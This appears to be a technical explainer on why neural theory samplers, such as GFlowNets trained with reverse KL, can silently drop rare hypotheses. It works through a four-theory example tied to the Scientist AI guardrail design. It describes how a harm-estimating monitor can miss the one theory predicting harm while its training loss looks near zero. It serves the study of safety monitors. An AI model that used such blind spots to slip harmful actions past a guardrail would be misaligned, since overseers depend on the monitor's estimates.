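# Why trained theory samplers miss hypotheses without intending to

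## What a theory sampler does and what it means to miss a theory

A theory sampler is a neural network that outputs candidate explanations of a body of data. Its designers train it to produce each explanation about as often as the evidence warrants. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as reweighting hypotheses in light of data. Some proposals for safer AI use theory samplers, notably the Scientist AI described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). This system would draw on many theories to estimate the probability of an event, such as a planned action injuring somebody. The network can leave out a theory that matters, and so get the probability wrong, even when nothing in the network or its training aims at the omission.

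A theory, or hypothesis, can here be a computer program, a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly cause which others) or a set of statements in ordinary language. The mathematics requires only that we can write the theory down and work out how well it fits the data.

### The posterior over theories

In Bayesian statistics, a theory's weight is the product of two numbers. One is the prior, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the theory's description in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and it depends on the choice of language. Bengio notes that a theory already in the scientific literature could have a very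 short description, because a reference to the paper could replace the full text, while a new theory has to be written out.

The other number is the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to the data that people actually observed. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of the theory T after the data have come in:

P(T | data) = 2^(−L(T)) × P(data | T) / Z

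Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all theories add up to one. Under this rule, a longer theory can be more probable than a shorter one, but its likelihood must double for every extra bit just to make the two equally probable.

A small invented case will serve as the running example and show the arithmetic. It has only four theories, A, B, C and D, and one proposed action. The action does no harm under A, B and C but certainly causes serious harm under D.

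| Theory | Description length | Likelihood | Score (2^(−L) × likelihood, in units of 2^(−16)) | Posterior | Serious harm from the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 0.30 | 19.20 | 0.60 | No |
| B | 11 bits | 0.30 | 9.60 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 12 bits | 0.18 | 2.88 | 0.09 | No |
| D | 16 bits | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 | Yes |

D fits the data slightly better than any of its rivals, but its description is six bits longer than A's. This makes its prior 64 times smaller than A's, and it gets one per cent of the posterior.

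The four scores add up to 32, and dividing each score by 32 gives the posterior column. This sum, called the normalising constant, is easy to compute for four theories but infeasible for all possible programs or causal graphs, because there are exponentially many of them, or infinitely many if descriptions can have any length. The posterior is then known only "up to a constant". We can score A and B and conclude that A is twice as probable as B, but we can't tell whether A's probability is 0.60 or 0.06 without accounting for the theories we haven't scored.

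Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to state the probability that the grass is wet if it has rained, but much harder to state the probability that it has rained if the grass is wet, because the second depends on every other possible cause, such as snow, sleet or a neighbour's sprinkler. They also picture the theories as a landscape in which altitude stands for probability, and a person who cannot see walks through it comparing spots with an altimeter. The mountains are the modes of the posterior, meaning theories or clusters of similar theories that are more probable than their surroundings. Even a low hill counts if the ground around it is lower still, so a theory as improbable as D can be a mode. The walker cannot work out from the altimeter readings on one mountain how many others there are.

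### Why train a network to sample

People want the posterior mainly to make predictions. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In the example, this average puts the probability of serious harm at 0.01. A system that kept only the best theory, A, would put it at zero.

The usual ways of training neural networks tend towards that second answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a learner scores just as well on the standard objectives if it puts all its belief in one of them. More data of the same kind does not always help. Bengio cites a result from the theory of causality that several causal graphs can fit an infinite amount of purely observational data and still imply different outcomes for an intervention.

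Nobody can compute the full average over an enormous set of theories, but random draws can approximate it. A thousand draws from the posterior in the example would contain roughly 600 copies of A, 300 of B, 90 of C and 10 of D, and the plain average of their predictions would be close to the exact figure. So the problem becomes how to draw theories with frequencies that match their posterior probabilities.

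Statisticians have long used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) for this. In its common form, the algorithm walks from theory to theory, comparing two scores at each step to decide whether to move or stay. The unknown constant cancels out of the comparison, and in the long run the walk visits every theory in proportion to its posterior probability, though this can take a very long time. If low-scoring theories separate two groups of high-scoring ones, the walk may spend nearly all its time in one group. Each new inference problem also requires a new walk.

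Amortized inference does most of this computation in advance, when engineers train a network. The trained network then answers each new question with a short computation. Bengio and colleagues see generalisation as a further advantage over MCMC, since a network may learn regularities among the theories scored in training and use them to guess where other good theories lie. The method they mention most is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object piece by piece. Training pushes the probability of building a given object towards being proportional to that object's score. This requires only the scores, so the constant can remain unknown.

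If the training loss falls to zero, the network samples exactly from the true posterior, and more computation can bring it closer to that point without more data from the real world. In practice, training stops well short of zero loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, with descriptions short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to handle. Whether the methods scale to theories about the world at large is an open question.

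Ordinary generative AI, such as an image generator, learns from examples of what it should produce. A theory sampler has no such examples, which would be draws from the posterior. It can only score a theory after something has proposed it. This matters a good deal for omissions, because a theory's score has no influence on training until the theory is proposed.

### The Scientist AI and the part that proposes theories

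Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting. It is meant to explain and predict, and one intended use is as a guardrail that blocks an action or withholds an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

The 2025 design has two components. The world model, which is the theory sampler, generates theories that explain the observations, ideally with frequencies that match the posterior. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The world model's samples serve as synthetic training data for the inference machine, so a theory that the world model rarely produces will also be rare in that data.

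Bengio launched the non-profit organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's more recent documents divide the work differently. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes a generator that explores hypotheses and an estimator that assigns probabilities. The technical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) calls the corresponding parts the Explainer and the Predictor. For a given question, the Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements, which are claims about the world whose truth the data do not show directly. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over several such sets. The Predictor can also answer in a single pass without the Explainer,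 which is faster but potentially less coherent. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, compares the Explainer to a scientist who proposes a theory.

The change in architecture changes how a theory can be missed. In the 2025 design, one component proposes theories and also weights them by how often it samples them. In the 2026 design, the Explainer proposes theories and the Predictor weights them. The Predictor might well give theory D its correct probability of 0.01 if asked about D, but that is of little use to the averaging step if the Explainer never proposes D. The term "theory sampler" fits the world model exactly and the Explainer somewhat loosely, since the 2026 paper presents the Explainer as a way to save computation and does not require its proposals to follow the posterior.

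Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to a lower safety standard than the estimator. They argue that a misleading or self-serving argument from the generator does no damage as long as a neutral estimator evaluates it. This reasoning works well for bad proposals but does not apply to missing ones, because the estimator cannot correct the weight of a theory it never receives. At best, it can take account of that theory in its direct, single-pass answers.

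Fornasiere and colleagues describe work on these designs as under way, with much left to do. The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for "contextualization", the step that separates facts from mere claims in the training data, but gives no finished algorithm for it. That summer, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) reported a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for the next phase. Because the designs are unfinished, claims about what a Scientist AI omits rest on the mathematics of the training methods and on experiments with smaller samplers.

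### Under-coverage

Write q(T) for the probability that the sampler produces theory T on a single draw. The coverage of T is the ratio

c(T) = q(T) / P(T | data)

A ratio of one means the sampler produces the theory as often as it should. Under-coverage means a ratio far below one. If a sampler should produce D with probability 0.01 but produces it with probability 0.0001, D turns up about once in 10,000 draws instead of about once in 100, and its coverage is 0.01. No natural cut-off separates under-coverage from ordinary imprecision, and how low a ratio is tolerable depends on what the theory predicts.

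We measure the shortfall as a ratio rather than a difference so that losing an improbable but important theory is easy to see. D is the only theory in the example that predicts harm, yet losing it altogether would move only one hundredth of the total probability. A measure of overall accuracy would barely change, but the ratio for D would be zero.

A theory can appear rarely or never without being under-covered. Suppose a fifth theory has a posterior probability of one in a billion and the sampler produces it with that same probability. It will almost certainly never appear in practice, but its coverage is exactly one. A theory can also be absent from a single batch by chance. This isn't under-coverage either, because coverage depends on the sampler's probabilities rather than on the contents of one batch. Even a perfect sampler will produce no copy of D in about 37 per cent of batches of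 100 draws.

The case is different when the prior gives a theory zero probability. No amount of data can then raise that probability, so the posterior is also zero and the ratio is undefined. The error comes from the choice of prior or of the language for theories, and a perfect sampler would reproduce it. The Scientist AI papers try to prevent this. The 2025 paper puts no limit on the length of theories, and Bengio and colleagues in 2026 require a positive prior probability for every causal model in their class. They also require the class to contain at least one correct model, arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unrestricted length can express every known scientific model. This defence is reasonable but limited, and the 2025 paper leaves open how to choose the language and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about that choice.

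A sampler can under-cover even a theory with a high prior, because the network may be unable to write the theory down. If the network can output at most 1,000 symbols and the theory needs 5,000 in the same notation, the sampler gives the theory zero probability even though its posterior probability is positive.

### Three kinds of error

Bengio sorts the errors of an approximate posterior into missing modes, spurious modes and locally inaccurate probabilities. A missing mode is a theory with a high posterior probability that the network treats as implausible. A spurious mode is an incorrect theory that the network treats as plausible. With locally inaccurate probabilities, the network has the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities, such as 0.57 for A and 0.33 for B.

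He regards inaccurate numbers as manageable, because engineers can measure the training error, tune the network further and put confidence intervals around its estimates. He is also little worried about spurious modes. If a false theory predicts a catastrophe, the system is overcautious and blocks a harmless action, but it still considers the correct theory. And because the network samples the spurious mode, engineers can check the sample against the data and train the network to stop producing it.

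Missing modes are the serious danger in his account because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm. He proposes a strict safety rule that rejects an action if, for any theory, the joint probability of that theory and of harm under it exceeds a threshold. For D that joint probability is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.001 would block the action in the example. But a sampler that gives D a probability of 0.0001 would let the action through. If somebody could identify D, this would be easy to fix, because comparing D's score with the sampler's probability would show an error to train on. But sampling from the network does not reveal the theories to which it gives almost no probability.

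A sampler can miss a theory and still get every comparison between the theories it does produce right. Suppose it never produces D and spreads D's probability of 0.01 over the other three in proportion, giving A 0.606, B 0.303 and C 0.091. A still comes out twice as often as B, as their scores of 19.20 and 9.60 require, and C is in the right proportion to both. The scores of these three theories add up to 31.68. Only someone who knew that the full sum was 32 would notice that something was missing, and nobody can compute that sum for a realistic set of theories. Some training objectives make the problem worse. Reverse KL, for example, penalises a missed theory only lightly.

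Bengio worries about theories with a large posterior probability, and D's, at 0.01, is not large. But his reasoning applies even more strongly to D, because a rare theory is harder to find by accident than a common one.

The network can omit D, and be badly wrong, without having any interest in hiding it. An omission is non-strategic when the prior, the data, the network's design and the training procedure determine it, regardless of the effects the omission would have on the world.

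Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in much this sense in the 2026 paper, where an honest Predictor may be mistaken but does not shape its answers to bring anything about. A blind spot is systematic under-coverage that is non-strategic in this way, whereas a deliberate omission occurs because of its expected effects. The paper's safety theorem concerns predictors whose errors form a coordinated pattern of harm, and it explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. A Predictor could satisfy every condition of that theorem even if the Explainer used with it never proposed D.

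## How reverse-KL training drops theories

To train a theory sampler, engineers need a number for how far its probabilities are from the posterior, so that they can adjust the network to make that number smaller. The usual choice is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(T) for the posterior probability of a theory and, as before, q(T) for the sampler's. There are two divergences, depending on which distribution comes first:

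Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(T) × ln[q(T) / p(T)]

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(T) × ln[p(T) / q(T)]

Both sums run over all theories and are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Both are zero when the sampler matches the posterior exactly and positive otherwise. Reverse KL weights each theory by the probability that the sampler produces it, while forward KL weights it by its posterior probability. A theory that the sampler almost never produces therefore has almost no weight in reverse KL.

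Engineers use reverse KL anyway because they can compute it. The posterior is the score divided by Z, the normalising constant, so

KL(q‖p) = average over q of [ln q(T) − ln score(T)] + ln Z

The last term does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The rest needs only draws from the sampler and their scores. Forward KL needs draws from the posterior, which nobody has yet. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes reverse KL as the standard choice in lattice field theory for this reason, and *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for neural samplers in general.

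### The price of an omission

Suppose that a sampler omits theories with a total posterior probability of m and is perfect in every other respect. It spreads the missing probability over the remaining theories in proportion, so q(T) = p(T) / (1 − m) for each theory that it still produces. The ratio q/p is then the same for all of them, and the sum collapses to

KL(q‖p) = −ln(1 − m)

In the running example, A, B, C and D have posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A sampler that drops D has a reverse KL of 0.01 nats. Dropping both C and D raises it to 0.11, and keeping only A raises it to 0.51. A sampler that keeps all four theories but moves 6.5 percentage points from A to B also has a reverse KL of about 0.01 nats. The penalty is about the same for losing D, the only theory that predicts harm, as for a modest misjudgement between two harmless theories, because it depends on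 the probability of the missing theory and not on what that theory predicts.

Forward KL has the term 0.01 × ln(0.01 / q(D)), which becomes infinite when q(D) reaches zero. In practice, networks normally compute their probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns any list of real numbers (logits) into positive probabilities that add up to one, so q(D) gets very small but stays above zero and the penalty stays finite. Each tenfold cut in q(D) adds roughly 0.023 nats to the forward KL, which keeps growing as q(D) shrinks, while the reverse KL levels off at 0.01.

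### What a perfectly trained sampler would do

If the network can represent any distribution over theories, the posterior is the unique minimum of both reverse and forward KL. A sampler that drops D has a small but positive reverse KL, while the posterior's is zero. So although reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", reverse KL doesn't prefer samplers that drop theories to the posterior itself.

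GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by fitting two kinds of distribution to a target with several peaks. The first is a bell curve with two adjustable parameters. As in textbook examples, it settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across the peaks under forward KL. The second is more flexible, with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, and it reproduces the whole target under either divergence.

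So if the target is the true posterior, an omission needs some further cause. One is a restricted family, meaning that no setting of the network can represent the posterior. Suppose the sampler names a theory by writing two binary symbols, with A as 00, B as 11, C as 01 and D as 10, and suppose it must choose the two symbols independently. The posterior favours matching symbols, and independent choices can't express this. Minimising each divergence exactly gives:

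| Theory | Posterior | Best fit under reverse KL | Best fit under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.815 | 0.421 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.121 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.148 | 0.269 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.189 |

Reverse KL gives almost no probability to B, the second most probable theory, because a sampler that wrote 11 often would also have to write 10, a poor theory, often. Forward KL keeps B but gives D 19 times its proper probability. D gains probability under both, so the popular summary is not a reliable guide to which theory will be lost. A network that chooses each symbol based on the earlier ones can write 11 often without writing 10 often, though a network of limited size will have other restrictions.

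Training can also stop at a poor local solution, where every small change increases the divergence even though a distant setting would lower it. He and colleagues map the divergence for a single bell curve fitted to two narrow peaks, at −3 and 3, each with half of the probability. The divergence has its low points where the curve covers one peak. Its value there is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, by the formula above, and the curve can move to the other peak only by passing through much worse fits.

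Even when the network can represent the posterior and doesn't get stuck in a local optimum, training may end before it learns the right probability for a rare theory, because the correction for that theory can be extremely small.

### The gradient for a theory that is nearly gone

Training changes the logits in small steps along the gradient, which is the rate at which the divergence changes with each logit. Take a softmax with one logit z for each theory, so that q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Raising z_i changes q_i at the rate q_i(1 − q_i) and every other q_j at the rate −q_i q_j. Putting these rates into the reverse KL and collecting terms gives

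∂KL(q‖p) / ∂z_i = q_i × [ln(q_i / p_i) − KL(q‖p)]

A negative value means that training raises the logit. The bracket correctly becomes more negative as D becomes rarer relative to its posterior probability. But the factor q_i in front shrinks much faster than the bracket grows in magnitude. q_i appears because a fixed change in a logit multiplies a probability by a roughly fixed factor, and doubling a probability of one in a million adds only another one in a million.

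For forward KL, the same calculation gives q_i − p_i, which has no such factor. The table compares the two results for D, with A, B and C in their correct proportions throughout.

| q(D) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Upward push on D's logit, reverse KL | Upward push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 0.00046 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0100 | 0.082 | 0.0000092 | 0.0100 |

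When q(D) is 0.005, the sampler produces D half as often as it should, and reverse KL corrects this at a reasonable rate. When q(D) is 0.000001, the error is far worse, but the gradient on D's logit is about 377 times weaker. With a learning rate of 1, raising that logit by 0.1 takes about 29 steps at 0.005 and nearly 11,000 at 0.000001. The gradient is strongest when D has roughly 37 per cent of its proper probability, and it weakens as D becomes rarer than that.

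The gradient is exactly zero for any sampler that omits some theories and samples the rest in the correct proportions. With four theories there are 14 such samplers, one for each way to leave out at least one theory but not all. None is a true minimum, since even a trace of probability on an omitted theory, such as D, would eventually grow back under the exact gradient. But training can stay close to one of these samplers for a very long time, and the loss will look steady throughout.

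These figures make reverse KL look better than it is in practice, because they assume that the computer sums over every theory. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of the sampler's own draws, and a batch without D contains no direct information about D's score.

### Trajectory balance

Bengio's group favours GFlowNets over direct minimisation of reverse KL, so it matters whether the same weakness carries over. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in which a GFlowNet builds a theory. One widely used training objective, trajectory balance, assigns each trajectory τ ending in theory T the loss

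L(τ) = (ln[Z × P_F(τ) / (score(T) × P_B(τ | T))])²

Here P_F(τ) is the probability that the network builds the theory by that route, and P_B(τ | T) is the share of T's score assigned to that route. The network learns Z along with its other parameters. If the loss is zero on every possible route, the network produces theories exactly in proportion to their scores, and Z equals the true normalising constant.

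The words "every possible" are essential. Suppose each theory has only one route, so that P_B is 1, and the sampler never produces D. If it produces A, B and C in the correct proportions to one another and learns Z as 31.68, the sum of their scores, the loss is exactly zero on all three. An engineer who monitored the loss on the sampler's own output would see zero loss even though D is missing.

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proves that when the training trajectories come from the current sampler (on-policy training), the average gradient of trajectory balance with respect to the sampler's parameters is twice the gradient of reverse KL over trajectories. *Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the objective, had already shown that the two gradients agree up to a constant factor. It also found that trajectory balance gives less noisy gradient estimates near the optimum.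 The lower noise helps training converge but doesn't change the direction of the average gradient.

The equivalence ends when the trajectories don't come from the sampler's current policy, and the objective can then produce a strong error signal for a missing theory. Take a sampler with q(D) = 0.000001. If someone supplies a trajectory that ends in D, its loss is about 85, which is huge. In the on-policy average, the same loss has a weight of one in a million and contributes only 0.000085. Whitammer and colleagues stress that trajectory balance can use trajectories from any source without reweighting them, which direct reverse-KL training can't easily do. They also report that exploratory trajectories help when the target has many modes.

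Researchers still disagree about which objective works best. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) tested forward KL, reverse KL and two other families of divergences as direct training losses and found that they often converged faster than the usual GFlowNet losses. Earlier work reported that trajectory balance gave better approximations than either KL divergence, particularly when few objects score well.

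### Targets that already leave theories out

So far the target has been the true posterior. If training instead targets a distribution that gives D far too little probability, even a perfectly trained sampler will sample D too rarely.

This happens easily in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a network to produce outputs that earn a high reward. A common version maximises the average reward R minus a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution π:

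average over q of R(T) − β × KL(q‖π)

If π is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness, and the method is called entropy-regularised RL. The q that maximises the objective is proportional to π(T) × exp(R(T) / β). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising reverse KL to this optimal q. The reward, the reference and β therefore determine the network's target distribution.

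The optimum is the posterior, prior times likelihood after normalization, if π is the prior, the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood, and β is 1. A uniform π with the logarithm of the full score as the reward works equally well. With that second choice, lowering β to 0.5 squares every score. Engineers may do this deliberately, through a "temperature" or a "reward exponent", when they want mostly high-scoring outputs. In the example, squaring gives A 0.786, B 0.196, C 0.018 and D 0.0002, so D's probability falls about 46-fold. Cubing the scores instead would reduce it more than 2,400-fold.

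Which theories lose probability depends on what the exponent applies to. Sharpening the full score lowers the probability of theories that are improbable overall. If π is the prior and β is 0.1, only the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, so theories that fit the data less well lose probability, even if they are simple. D fits slightly better than its rivals, so its probability roughly doubles, to 0.019. C fits worst and falls from 0.09 to 0.001.

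GX-Chen and colleagues show how extreme such targets can be. Suppose two outputs are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimum makes the higher-reward output about 10^43 times more probable. If two outputs earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio they had in the reference, whatever β is. A sampler that began by producing one correct theory 15 times as often as another would therefore still do so after perfect training. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that when models are trained on answers a computer can check, the update multiplies the reference probabilities and so neglects rare but correct lines of reasoning.

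In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula predicts that the original preference will survive, but it predicts a complete collapse only if that preference was already very strong, so part of the effect may come from the training process and not the target.

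*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this argument by concluding that the regularisation prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the regularised optimum. The proof is sound, but that probability could be as small as 10^−43, which a user of the sampler could not distinguish from zero.

Switching the penalty to forward KL does not solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty towards the reference defines another family of targets, which can be just as narrow, and that it differs from forward-KL training towards the posterior. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties on a small task with more than one correct answer. It computed rewards and penalties exactly over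 all possible outputs, so sampling noise during training could not explain the results. Entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetric alternative each either lost accuracy or moved further from the reference's spread over correct answers than the paper's own penalty did.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the reward term. Maximising average reward favours concentrating probability on few outcomes, and the penalty only counteracts this. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This is the right kind of goal for a theory sampler if the reward is the score. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good outputs become equally probable. This suits tasks such as drug discovery, where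 any good molecule is welcome, but it would give A and D the same weight if both passed the threshold, even though the evidence doesn't support equal weights.

### Experiments that compare the divergences

In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared the two divergences by training networks to read a dataset and output a distribution over a statistical model's parameters. They varied the architecture and the form of the output distribution, which was either a bell curve or a normalizing flow (a flexible distribution that a network makes by bending a simple one through reversible steps).

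In one of their tasks, the network must infer the centres of two clusters from five-dimensional data. Swapping the cluster labels doesn't change the fit, so each good answer has an equally good counterpart with the centres swapped, and the posterior has more than one mode. The table gives results for a transformer with a flow on this task and on a nonlinear regression with 25 input variables. Lower values are better throughout.

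| Task | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | Distance from MCMC samples | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Two clusters | Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Nonlinear regression | Distance from MCMC samples | 36.32 | 36.00 |
| Nonlinear regression | Prediction error | 539.3 | 102.6 |

On the clusters, forward KL comes much closer to the reference samples than reverse KL does, and plots show that it keeps both versions of the answer while reverse KL keeps only one. Replacing the bell curve with a more flexible flow cut the distance from 2.40 to 1.20 under forward KL but left it at about 3.0 under reverse KL. This suggests that training got stuck and that the restricted family was not the main obstacle, though flows have limits too.

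Reverse-KL training nevertheless gives slightly better predictions on the same task. The mode it loses is only a relabelling of the one it keeps, so losing it doesn't harm predictions. A theory sampler that dropped D, however, would lose a prediction that no other theory makes. The result still shows that good predictions on ordinary data are weak evidence of good coverage.

On the regression tasks, reverse KL's prediction error is about a fifth of forward KL's, which Mittal and colleagues tentatively attribute to forward KL averaging over modes. The distances to the MCMC samples are much less informative, because both networks are hardly closer to those samples than random draws from the prior, which score 36.46. The researchers call this measure a crude proxy because the MCMC samples are only approximate.

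The older lattice experiments show a lost mode more clearly. Nicoli and colleagues trained flows to sample configurations of a simple physical field on a grid. The field's laws stay the same if every value switches sign. Beyond a critical setting, the field takes either mostly positive or mostly negative values, so the distribution splits into two equal modes with very little probability between them.

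On a grid of 16 by 8 points, an ordinary flow trained with reverse KL produced only one of the modes. Its estimated coverage, which is close to 1 when a sampler reaches the whole distribution, was around 0.5. A flow trained with forward KL matched the reference simulation closely. On a grid of 64 by 8 points, the reverse-KL flows missed most of the distribution, while the forward-KL flow still matched the simulation.

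Dropping half of a distribution adds 0.69 nats to the reverse KL regardless of grid size, while other errors tend to grow with the grid. Recovering a lost mode therefore probably reduces the loss by a smaller fraction in larger problems. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't fully explain the results here, because the flows on the larger grid were poor approximations in general.

Nicoli and colleagues also built the sign symmetry into some of the reverse-KL flows, which made them treat positive and negative configurations alike. This restored the second mode on the small grid but was not enough on the large one. It works only because physicists know in advance that the second mode exists and how to reach it from the first, and nobody has a comparable rule for turning theory A into theory D.

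High-quality samples can also hide the problem. He et al. tested samplers on a distribution with 2^32 modes of unequal weight. The sampler trained with plain reverse KL found only one mode. Its samples still scored better on energy, a standard measure of how plausible individual samples are, than samples from the methods that covered more modes.

### What the remedies cost

Forward KL becomes practical if the training data are simulated. The engineer draws a theory from the prior, uses it to generate a dataset, and trains the network to predict the theory from the dataset. Mittal and colleagues explain that, averaged over simulated datasets, this is equivalent to minimising forward KL, without drawing from the posterior for any particular dataset. In the example, about one in 113 draws from the prior would be D, and each of those draws would train the network to put probability on D.

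Forward-KL training has two drawbacks. First, every theory must be able to generate complete datasets, which is easy for a regression and very hard for a theory about the world at large. Drawing from the prior is also hopeless for long theories, since a prior of 2^(−L) would produce a given 100-bit theory about once in 10^30 draws. Second, the network learns only from simulated data, so it can fail on real data that none of the theories describes well. When Mittal and colleagues tested flow-based networks on data from a process outside the assumed model, the prediction error was 8.56 under forward KL and 0.12 under reverse KL. Training the reverse-KL network on data from the actual process reduced its error to 0.055. Forward KL can't train on such data because it needs to know which theory produced each dataset.

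An alternative is to keep the real data and estimate forward KL by drawing theories from the current sampler and giving more weight to those it produces too rarely. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, found that this can produce very narrow samplers, even with 1,000 draws per estimate. They suspect a "circular pathology", in which the sampler is corrected using its own draws. In the running example, a batch that contains only A, B and C in their correct proportions would give every draw the same weight, so the estimate would not show that D is missing, even though the objective is forward KL.

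McNamara and colleagues avoid this circularity with annealing. Their algorithm starts with draws from the prior and introduces the data gradually, by raising the likelihood to a power that climbs from 0 to 1. At each stage it discards poor candidates, copies good ones and alters them slightly. It doesn't use the trained network, so the network's blind spots can't influence the draws. In their experiments, the resulting networks matched the posterior more accurately than existing methods did. The method requires a separate multi-stage computation for each dataset during training.

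*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) reviews why annealing can also fail. Its success depends heavily on the choice of intermediate stages, and it works poorly when the starting distribution is too different from the target. In simulations of proteins, heating can unfold the molecule completely, so the hot configurations hold little information about the folded one. An abrupt change along the path, like the one between ice and water, can also break the link between the early and late stages. Annealing could similarly lose a theory that becomes plausible only once nearly all the data are in, because the algorithm might discard the theory's early versions.

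He et al. keep reverse KL but add random noise to both the sampler's outputs and the target before comparing them. Their diffusive KL sums the divergences over several noise strengths. Strong noise merges separate peaks, so training pulls a sampler on one peak towards its neighbours, while weak noise keeps the fine detail accurate. The sum is still smallest when the sampler matches the original target exactly.

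On a test with 40 separate peaks in two dimensions, plain reverse-KL samplers missed most of the peaks, while the diffusive version covered all of them. The diffusive version took 2.5 hours to train on the distribution with 2^32 modes, and two leading competitors took 3.5 hours each. But each training step needs a short MCMC run, which may be slow for complicated targets. Training was sometimes unstable near the end, and the method did poorly on a larger system of 55 particles. The sampler also can't provide the probability of its outputs, so nobody can correct its remaining errors by reweighting.

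A more basic obstacle for theories is that programs and causal graphs have no built-in notion of nearness. A little noise moves a point in space to a nearby point, which usually has a similar score, but changing one symbol of a program can turn a good theory into nonsense. Someone would have to invent a form of blurring that links theory D to the theories the sampler already produces, and the theories in between might still score badly.

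## Theories that training never visits

In practice, training scores only the theories the sampler builds, so a mode can stay missing because the sampler never produces it during training.

### The training loop

One round of GFlowNet training has four steps.

1. **Build.** The network starts from nothing and adds one piece at a time until it picks a stop symbol. If only one route leads to a theory, the theory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices along it.
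2. **Score.** An ordinary program multiplies the theory's prior by its likelihood.
3. **Compare.** Trajectory balance sets the true score against the score that the network's own probability implies, which is that probability times Z. Suppose the network currently produces A with probability 0.30 and its estimate of Z is 32. The implied score is 9.6, the true score is 19.2, and the loss is the squared logarithm of their ratio, 0.48.
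4. **Update.** The optimiser changes the network slightly, so that the choices leading to A become more probable.

In on-policy training, the next round draws its theories from the updated network, so each update affects which theories get scored in that round.

In the running example, A, B, C and D have descriptions of 10, 11, 12 and 16 bits. An untrained network that chose every bit at random would write A once in 1,024 draws and D once in 65,536. With batches of 1,024 draws, A would turn up about once per batch, B every second batch, C every fourth and D every 64th. The early updates therefore come mostly from A, B and C, together with theories that fit badly, and they raise the probability of the choices that A, B and C share. If D requires a different choice, these updates make it rarer, so the sampler's chance to learn about D depends on D turning up early enough. A 16-bit theory has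 a fair chance, but a 40-bit theory would take about a billion batches to appear, even if the network stayed random.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They split the average loss into two parts, where Q is the share of training draws that each group of theories receives:

average loss = Q(easy) × loss on easy theories + Q(hard) × loss on hard theories

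Training usually fits the easy theories first, so their part of the loss shrinks towards zero. The rest is the loss on the hard theories multiplied by Q(hard), and this product can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong about them.

They also prove a general version of the earlier example, in which a sampler omitted D at zero loss. Whenever the average on-policy loss is exactly zero, the network's implied score is correct for every theory it can produce and zero for every theory it cannot. With a softmax network, a missing theory keeps the loss above zero, but by too little to notice.

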